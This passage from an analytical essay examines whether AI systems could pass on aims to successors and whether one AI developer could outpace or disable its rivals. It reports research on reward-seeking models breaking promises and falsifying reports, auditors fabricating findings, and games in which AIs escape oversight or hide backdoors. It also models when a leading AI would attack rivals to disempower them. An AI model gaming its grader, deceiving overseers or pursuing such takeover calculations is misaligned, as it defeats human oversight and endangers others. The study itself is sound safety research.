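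In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with one kind of animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession too, although the training data never mentioned the animal. If aims spread in the same way, an AI could pass its own to its successor through data that looks harmless and that an inspector would approve.

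*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 sequences at a time and then asked questions such as which animal the model liked best. In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But when the researchers removed the short introduction used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."), the share was only 12.9%.

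The effect also depended on how they trained the student. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The student picked up the animal preference when the add-on was the right size, but not when they trained the whole model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but its methods are not public, so it is still partly open whether training the whole model can pass on the preference too. For now, subliminal learning looks like an unreliable way for an AI to pass on its aims. A teacher can still pass on habits through answers that openly display them.

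### What training favours

Training can also give a model aims that no teacher passed on. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, determines which attempts earn a reward. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

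Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader prefers one behavior and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy then behaves as its supposed grader prefers, the model is acting on what it believes the grader wants.

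In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and leaders want honesty. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, had similar results.

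The researchers also used harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the models' tendency to follow the grader grew on average during training, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes such measurements harder.

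*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why training might favour reward-seeking. A habit that works on one kind of task gets practice only there, while guessing what the grader wants can help on every task. The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The paper's author warns against taking the details too seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups.

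A small advantage can have a large effect. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in one attempt out of a thousand, and each stage of training doubles its odds. After ten stages the behaviour appears in about half of all attempts, and after twenty in 99.9%.

Developers may be able to predict some of these changes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this general type from evolutionary theory, in which a behaviour spreads faster the more its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers could predict which bad habits would grow under different scoring rules, and they changed the training to suppress some of them. The habits they describe are stylistic, such as unnecessary formatting. A change in aims would be harder to predict this way, because someone must first recognise the new aim in the model's behaviour.

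Not every model becomes a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction also improved a model's behaviour in situations it had not trained on. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the core results on a small open model but got much weaker results on other models.

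Whether aims persist also depends on who does the grading. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model score its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used the scores as its training reward. The 60 runs all ended somewhat differently. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, but later versions took on identities ranging from Llama-3, another company's model, to the "Guardian Angel of China". This was a toy project with a very small model, but it is a warning about chains in which each AI judges its successor by its own changing standards. Armstrong's scheme keeps people involved partly to prevent such drift.

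### Is checking easier than building?

One reply to these worries is that an AI might be able to recognise a trustworthy successor even if it could not easily have designed one, just as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones, using games between a *Guard*, which tries to maintain oversight, and a *Houdini*, which tries to escape it. They worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability, which they measured using Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

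They then calculated how well a chain of checks would work when every check has to succeed. A trusted Guard checks a slightly stronger AI, which becomes the next Guard if it passes, and this repeats until the chain reaches an AI 400 points above the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Chance the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
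| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks. The other figures are very low for a system whose failure could be permanent, and the chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens.

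Adding more steps does not always help. Each check becomes easier because the gap is smaller, but there are more chances to fail. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini ten times out of eleven, both sides gain equally from greater ability, and the target is 400 points above the first Guard. A single check succeeds 50% of the time. Two checks succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four checks succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. So the small improvements per generation that Armstrong requires are not enough if even a check between equals often fails.

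These figures are not forecasts for real AI systems, because the researchers instructed the Houdinis to cheat, and escaping in a role-play is very different from actually escaping. They also measured single checks and used those to calculate the results for whole chains, although mistakes in a real chain could affect one another. The comparison between games is more useful. In Mafia, greater ability helped detection more than deception. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more, but only because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Once they had a working backdoor, they were no better at hiding it.

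More recent work suggests that a weak AI can learn to check other models well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models and find behaviours that the researchers had planted. Its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged harmless models.

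Under the first two scoring rules, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false accusations rare. An auditor can thus develop faulty aims in the same way as the models it inspects. Rosu and Wang also cite earlier evidence that developers' auditing systems largely fail against models hardened to resist them.

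The auditor had another advantage that a real chain would lack, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and could score the audit against a known right answer. Nobody has a known right answer for the aims of a new successor. An AI can check a successor's code by running it, but it cannot easily check what the successor would do with power it does not yet have. The work of Højmark and colleagues shows why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a successor's aims, since a model whose only aim is to satisfy its grader can behave perfectly while the grader is watching.

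An AI that builds its own successor has some advantages in checking whether it keeps the same aims. It can spend far more time on the task than a person could, examine the successor's internal activity, and choose a design that is easier to inspect even if it performs a little worse. But if the builder's own aims have changed, it can use the same advantages to hide the change. Peers from other developers could also inspect the successor and are less likely to share the builder's faults, but they would need access that a rival may not want to give.

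## Does a small lead grow or shrink?

AIs from rival developers can check one another's successors only while they stay roughly equal. In the four-developer example, the scores after one round were 108, 109, 103 and 99. Over many rounds, those small differences could vanish or become enormous, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how quickly rivals learn what the leader has learned.

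### Three kinds of growth

Suppose AI does all the work of building its successors, and let *x* be its capability at research. A simple law for how fast capability grows is

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*ᵖ

The constant *k* covers everything else that affects the speed of progress, such as computing power. The exponent *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When capability doubles, progress becomes twice as fast if *p* = 1 and four times as fast if *p* = 2. If *p* = ½, it becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because improvements get harder to find almost as quickly as the AI gets better at finding them.

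Now take two developers with the same *k* who learn nothing from each other. Each one's percentage growth rate is *k* *x*ᵖ⁻¹. Below *p* = 1 this rate falls as capability rises, so the follower grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio between them falls towards 1. At *p* = 1 the ratio stays constant, and above *p* = 1 it widens. With *k* = 1 and starting capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the results are:

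| *p* | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| ½ | 10 | 36 | 35.4 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 19,824 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

With *p* = 2, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1, when the follower has only reached 9. Real capability can't become infinite, so some limit must stop this growth, but the leader could be far ahead by then.

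Biologists and chemists who study the origin of life know these cases. In the 1970s Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied rings of molecules that help one another copy themselves. Such rings grow faster than exponentially, and once one is established, a better newcomer can hardly displace it. Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith later described the general pattern for competing replicators. All survive when growth is slower than exponential, the fittest wins when it is exponential, and whichever is already most common wins when it is faster.

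In the AI version, being fitter means having a larger *k*. If the leader's *k* is 10% higher and *p* = ½, the ratio settles at 1.21. With *p* = 1, it grows without limit. With *p* = 2, an early start matters a great deal, but a follower starting at 0.9 still wins if its *k* is more than about 11% higher.

### What a lead in time is worth

A lead measured in time, by contrast, stays constant. In every row of the table, the follower reaches each stage about 0.1 time units after the leader. This is true even when *p* = 2, although the leader then achieves more and more during that delay.

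If capability doubles once every *D* months and the lead is *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead is 26 doublings, which makes the leader about 67 million times as capable. A small lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if capability doubles many times before the nearest rival can catch up.

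AI progress is much slower than a doubling every week. METR finds that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean completing tasks 2.8 times as long. Task length is only a rough measure of research ability, but the time it takes to build a model also suggests slower progress. Each generation takes three to six months, so a six-month lead is one or two generations.

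Daniel Kokotajlo used similar reasoning in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue against the view that gradual progress keeps rivals level. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead today. The leader could therefore end up far ahead even if the change took years and involved no sudden jump.

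This argument holds if leads stay equally long while everything else speeds up. If followers also catch up ten times faster, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months and the leader gains nothing from the speedup. Some parts of catching up, such as working out how a rival's method works, would probably speed up, but others, such as building a data centre, might not.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

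In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether one small project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

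The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought a few key insights are rarely enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

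Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger when:

- earlier wins make later wins easier
- quality depends on a few crucial design choices
- the first to reach a resource can take it and defend it cheaply

A lead tends to be smaller when competitors need inputs from one another, share technical standards, or can see what the others are doing. Hanson thought such leaks of information explained much of history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers, mainly, in his view, because information leaked more easily by then.

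Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added some, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Yudkowsky argued that recursivity and cumulative advantage explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but the people designing the next tools still had the same brains, whereas an AI that improves AI also changes the designer. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

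Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that the same book reprints. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that larger and better brains remained a net advantage. That counts against sharply diminishing returns to intelligence. However, it is weak evidence about *p*, because a brain that is better at outwitting others need not be any faster at designing a better brain.

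In terms of the growth law, Yudkowsky expected a high *p*, and Hanson expected so much leakage that no single project's growth would matter much. Both could be right, so it helps to add leakage to the equation.

### Adding leakage

Call the leader's capability *x* and the follower's *y*. Suppose the follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

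d*y*/d*t* = *k* *y*ᵖ + *c*(*x* − *y*)

The constant *c* is the leakage rate. If *p* = 1, any leakage lets the follower catch up in the long run. If *p* = 2, the ratio narrows only while *c* is greater than *k* *y*, the percentage growth rate the follower would have from its own research alone. That growth rate keeps rising, so with a fixed leakage rate, learning from the leader eventually becomes too slow to narrow the ratio.

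With *k* = 1, *c* = 5 and the same starting points as before, the ratio of leader to follower falls from 1.11 to 1.01 by time 0.8, then rises to 1.07 at 0.99 and 1.6 at 0.999. Without leakage, the ratio at those last two times would be 12 and 112. So leakage greatly delays the point when the leader pulls away, and if growth hits some other limit first, the leader may never pull away. If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research, *c* rises too and the follower can keep up throughout.

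This makes a long period of close competition hard to interpret. It could mean that *p* is below 1, or that *p* is above 1 and progress has so far been slow enough for leakage to hide the effect.

### The gaps between developers

Some people in the industry expect leads to grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first developer to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close. It cites a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The paper describes the mechanism as exponentially compounding progress in which any gap can only grow. Exponential growth alone would leave the ratio between leader and follower unchanged, so the doctrine requires either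 *p* above 1 or a larger *k* for the leader.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI lists the scores by model and release date up to August 2026. Taking each developer's best model at the end of August in each year gives the following gaps:

| Developer | Points behind the leader, August 2025 | Points behind the leader, August 2026 |
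|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | Leader |
| xAI | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Google | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 7.3 |

Many of these scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the exact order means little. Google's 2026 score may also understate its best model's ability, because it comes from a Flash model, part of a faster and cheaper line. Even so, the gap between first and eighth place fairly clearly shrank, by more than half in the year to August 2026. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so all eight developers were then within about six months of the leader.

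If leads compound quickly, OpenAI should have been the first to pull away. Ten of the thirteen models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026 were OpenAI's. But Google took the record twice, soon losing it both times, and then Anthropic overtook OpenAI with Claude Fable 5.

The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a good test of leakage because one developer clearly had them first. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, scored higher than both but three points below the full o1. By the end of March, Google had the best model. OpenAI therefore stayed ahead for only about six months, even though reasoning models had more than doubled the pace of progress at the frontier.

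Making full use of the idea took longer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist looked at each developer's scores separately and found that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI about a year earlier. OpenAI's lead lasted long enough to matter commercially, but it did not compound.

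### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, help measure how quickly capability spreads beyond the top developers. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the overall frontier for each day from January to late May 2026. The open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month lag.

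Four months is a low estimate because it counts an open model as having caught up once the older model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI also thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise more for public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

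Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

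Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a five-point gain at the top of an index may be a larger or smaller improvement than a five-point gain at the bottom. This is a serious problem for any claim about how fast capability is growing, but a lag measured in months mostly avoids it, because stretching the scale does not change the date on which the frontier passed a given level.

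But we can't infer *p* from a lag in months, because without leakage and with equal *k*, the lag stays constant whatever *p* is. A lag that has stayed at a few months while frontier progress more than doubled in speed is evidence that followers have also sped up, but it also means the gap in capability has grown. At the old rate of 6 points a year, four months was a gap of 2 points, and at the new rate it is almost 5.

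### How ideas leak, and how developers stop them

Ideas spread from one company to another through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. Even a product announcement helps rivals, because they learn that something is possible.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is more direct. Companies distill their own models, but a rival can distill any model it can access. The new model benefits from expensive research without anyone having to repeat it.

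Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, helps a follower catch up with the leader more than overtake it, because the answers are only as good as the model that produced them. It also depends on the leader selling access. A company that kept its best model for internal research could still use it to build the next one, without giving rivals anything to distil.

Leading companies already have unreleased models. In December 2026, Anthropic published data that included three of its own, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November. Public scores could therefore stay close while the real gap between two companies grows.

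Companies also work to keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that its ideas would help rivals and that it can keep at least some of those ideas from leaking.

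A leader may also choose to give up some of its lead. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures on behalf of Anthropic but pointed out problems with the one Pachocki suggested. If the leaders stopped at a limit, the others would have time to reach it. That would keep the population more equal, but only if the others stopped there too.

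### Chips do not leak

Unlike an idea, a chip can be used by only one developer at a time. Yudkowsky raised this point in 2008, with the example of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. Today a few large companies own or rent most of the world's AI chips, and they can spend their profits on more. This could give a leader a permanently larger *k*, even if every idea leaked immediately.

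Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives a sense of how much chips matter. Progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If one company's labour, including the work of its AIs, is twice as productive as its rival's, the company progresses about 1.5 times as fast with the same chips. The rival could make up for this with about 2.3 times as much computing power. A company with a slightly worse AI and far more chips can therefore progress faster than the leader, but a leader that also has the most chips is very hard to catch.

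Large differences in computing power have so far produced small differences in results. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months later and scored within about a point of it, using an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth as many. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and both figures leave out the experiments that came before each training run, but an error large enough to remove the difference in computing power seems unlikely.

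Anthropic reported in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning.

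If algorithms matter more than chips, a small lead could either grow or shrink. Algorithms can leak in a way that chips can't, which helps followers catch up. But a leader can use a better algorithm at once, without waiting for a new factory, which makes rapid compounding more plausible. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. If that is true, some of its methods have not leaked yet.

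### Is the feedback strong enough?

Researchers have a way to estimate whether *p* is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes it using the ratio

*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

In common models, if AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed, progress keeps accelerating when *r* is above 1 and dwindles when it is below 1. In the simplest of these models, *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is. If efficiency triples while research inputs double, *r* is about 1.6.

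Measuring efficiency is difficult because some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model in 2026 that would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power with 2025 methods. But the 2026 training run was also larger, and at the 2025 size the new methods would have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 2.5. If research inputs doubled over the year, using the lower figure would reduce *r* from 1.7 to 1.3. Davidson guesses that the real effect is small, and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

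The public record contains one clear acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards, and both trends were close to straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of capability, including the hyperbolic curve that *p* above 1 produces. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, driven by reasoning models. This pattern looks more like one large improvement than continuous feedback, but the index has no fixed unit, so the straight lines don't rule out continuous feedback.

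Progress within companies may be speeding up again. METR estimated in November that AI research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year, and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

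There are two reasons to doubt that extrapolation. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Rivals with enough money can match the part that comes from computing power. A simpler explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic may just have received the boost from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In that case Anthropic's speed doubled once, and there is no particular reason to expect it to double again.

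OpenAI's figures are also ambiguous. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that the pre-training results of OpenAI's models have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than they did between 2022 and 2025. Measures of the finished models' capabilities have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

The evidence so far fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader. But they did so while people still chose the research directions and each generation took months. If AI cut the doubling time from four months to one and followers stayed four months behind, the leader's advantage would rise from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16.

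## Could the leader disable its rivals before they can defend themselves?

A leader that can disable its rivals does not need a lasting lead. It might, for example, corrupt their models through a cyberattack or get a government to close their data centres. The rivals would try to protect themselves first, so a short lead is enough only if attacks are quick to prepare or defences are slow to build.

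### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this race into a simple model, which appears to exist only as a draft that they shared for comment. It has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* (LT) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
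- *Attack time* (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. "Takeoff" has a narrower meaning than usual, since an AI could complete it well before becoming superintelligent.

Start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. Its attack can come at TT + AT at the earliest. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AI prevails if its attack comes before that:

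TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

In this model, a ten-year takeoff gives the follower no more protection than a one-week takeoff if the lag between the two AIs is the same. The follower also has to finish its defence in less time than the leader's attack takes, because it starts later. If an attack takes 30 days and the follower is 15 days behind, the follower has 15 days to finish its defence.

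The three remaining times can be ordered in six ways, and four of these orders are enough to determine the outcome. The probabilities below are an example from the draft, for someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Does the leader prevail? | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
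| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so this person should give the leader at least a 92% chance.

A more precise method gives each time a bell curve, with an average and a standard deviation. LT + DT − AT then follows a bell curve too, and the leader prevails whenever it is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, here in days:

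| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

In the second example, the follower finishes its defence an average of 12 days before the attack, and the standard deviation of that margin is only 4.4 days. The outcome is nearly certain only because we assume we know the times this precisely. If the attack took 30 ± 15 days, the leader's chance would rise to about 0.22.

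Real lags vary a lot between rivals. Epoch AI's figures put only about three weeks between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026, while open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier earlier that year. If an attack took two months, the leader could disable the developers of open-weight models before they finished their takeoff. Its closest rival would survive if it could defend itself within about five weeks of finishing its own takeoff.

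Faster AI favours the leader in this model unless the lag shrinks too. In the second example above, doubling the speed of both attack and defence cuts the attack time to 15 days and the defence time to 1.5. If the lag stays at 15 days, the leader wins on average. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same reasoning in reverse to suggest limiting AIs' access to resources. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer, it loses.

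### Changing the assumptions

The model depends on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out what happens without the first four and briefly discuss the others.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Only the leader can attack and only the follower can defend | Little, because the leader still gains most by attacking, and a follower that attacks leaves itself open to the leader |
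| Both act as soon as they can | The leader attacks only if the likely gain outweighs the cost of failure |
| Both know who is ahead | An AI that is unsure leans towards defence |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to beat every rival, so it is less likely to prevail |
| A finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does | Relative capability matters, and so does the course of the takeoff |
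| There is only one round | They leave this to future work |
| Neither knows what the other has decided | The leader has to consider that its attack may prompt a defence |
| The two cannot bargain | A leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep a deal |

The second change matters most, because it gives the leader a choice. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, *G* what it gains from victory compared with leaving its rival alone, and *C* what it loses if the attack fails. A leader that maximises its expected gain attacks if

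*p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If the leader would lose as much by failing as it would gain by winning, it needs better than even odds to attack. If it would lose nine times as much, it needs a better than 90% chance of success. A leader that believed the 92% figure would attack unless it stood to lose at least 11.5 times as much as it stood to gain. If it would lose nothing by failing, any chance of success would be enough. The follower's choice is easier, because it would lose everything if attacked while undefended. It should therefore build defenses even if it has only a small chance of finishing them in time.

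Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both AIs more cautious, because an AI that prepares an attack while its rival is ahead may lose everything before it can strike. This uncertainty is realistic, since leading companies keep their best models private for months. Secrecy therefore helps keep the peace in the model. Political scientists often treat secrecy as a cause of war, because states that misjudge each other's strength fail to reach a deal. The model gives the opposite result because its AIs cannot make deals.

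A leader with several rivals has to disable all of them before any can defend itself. If it had a 92% chance against each of seven rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would beat all seven only 56% of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if the rivals all use the same software, one flaw could expose them all, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs more varied. More AIs also mean more possible attackers, and even a small chance each year that one attacks and wins would add up over the decades. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely.

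The fifth assumption makes the course of the takeoff irrelevant. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the course does matter. In his example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival starts driving most of its own improvement. If a vastly more capable attacker can break through a finished defence, the leader can still defeat a follower that completes its defences in time.

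### Is attack cheaper than defence?

How long attack and defence take depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to succeed against a defender who spends a given amount. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides spend more.

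Their main example is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, while the defender independently finds and fixes *D*. The average number that the attacker knows and the defender has missed is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
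|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender later. If each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, but a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves the attacker few or none to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line but a large one can cover the whole front. They inferred that better automated tools for finding flaws could favour attackers for a while and defenders in the end. Defenders also benefit if those tools tend to find the same flaws.

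The later shift in favour of defence is less certain when the attacker is also more capable. The formula assumes that each side could find every flaw if it tried hard enough. A leader one generation ahead might understand kinds of flaw that its rival cannot recognise. If the rival can find only eight of the ten flaws, two will remain however much it spends. Defenders also have to find flaws faster than new code adds them.

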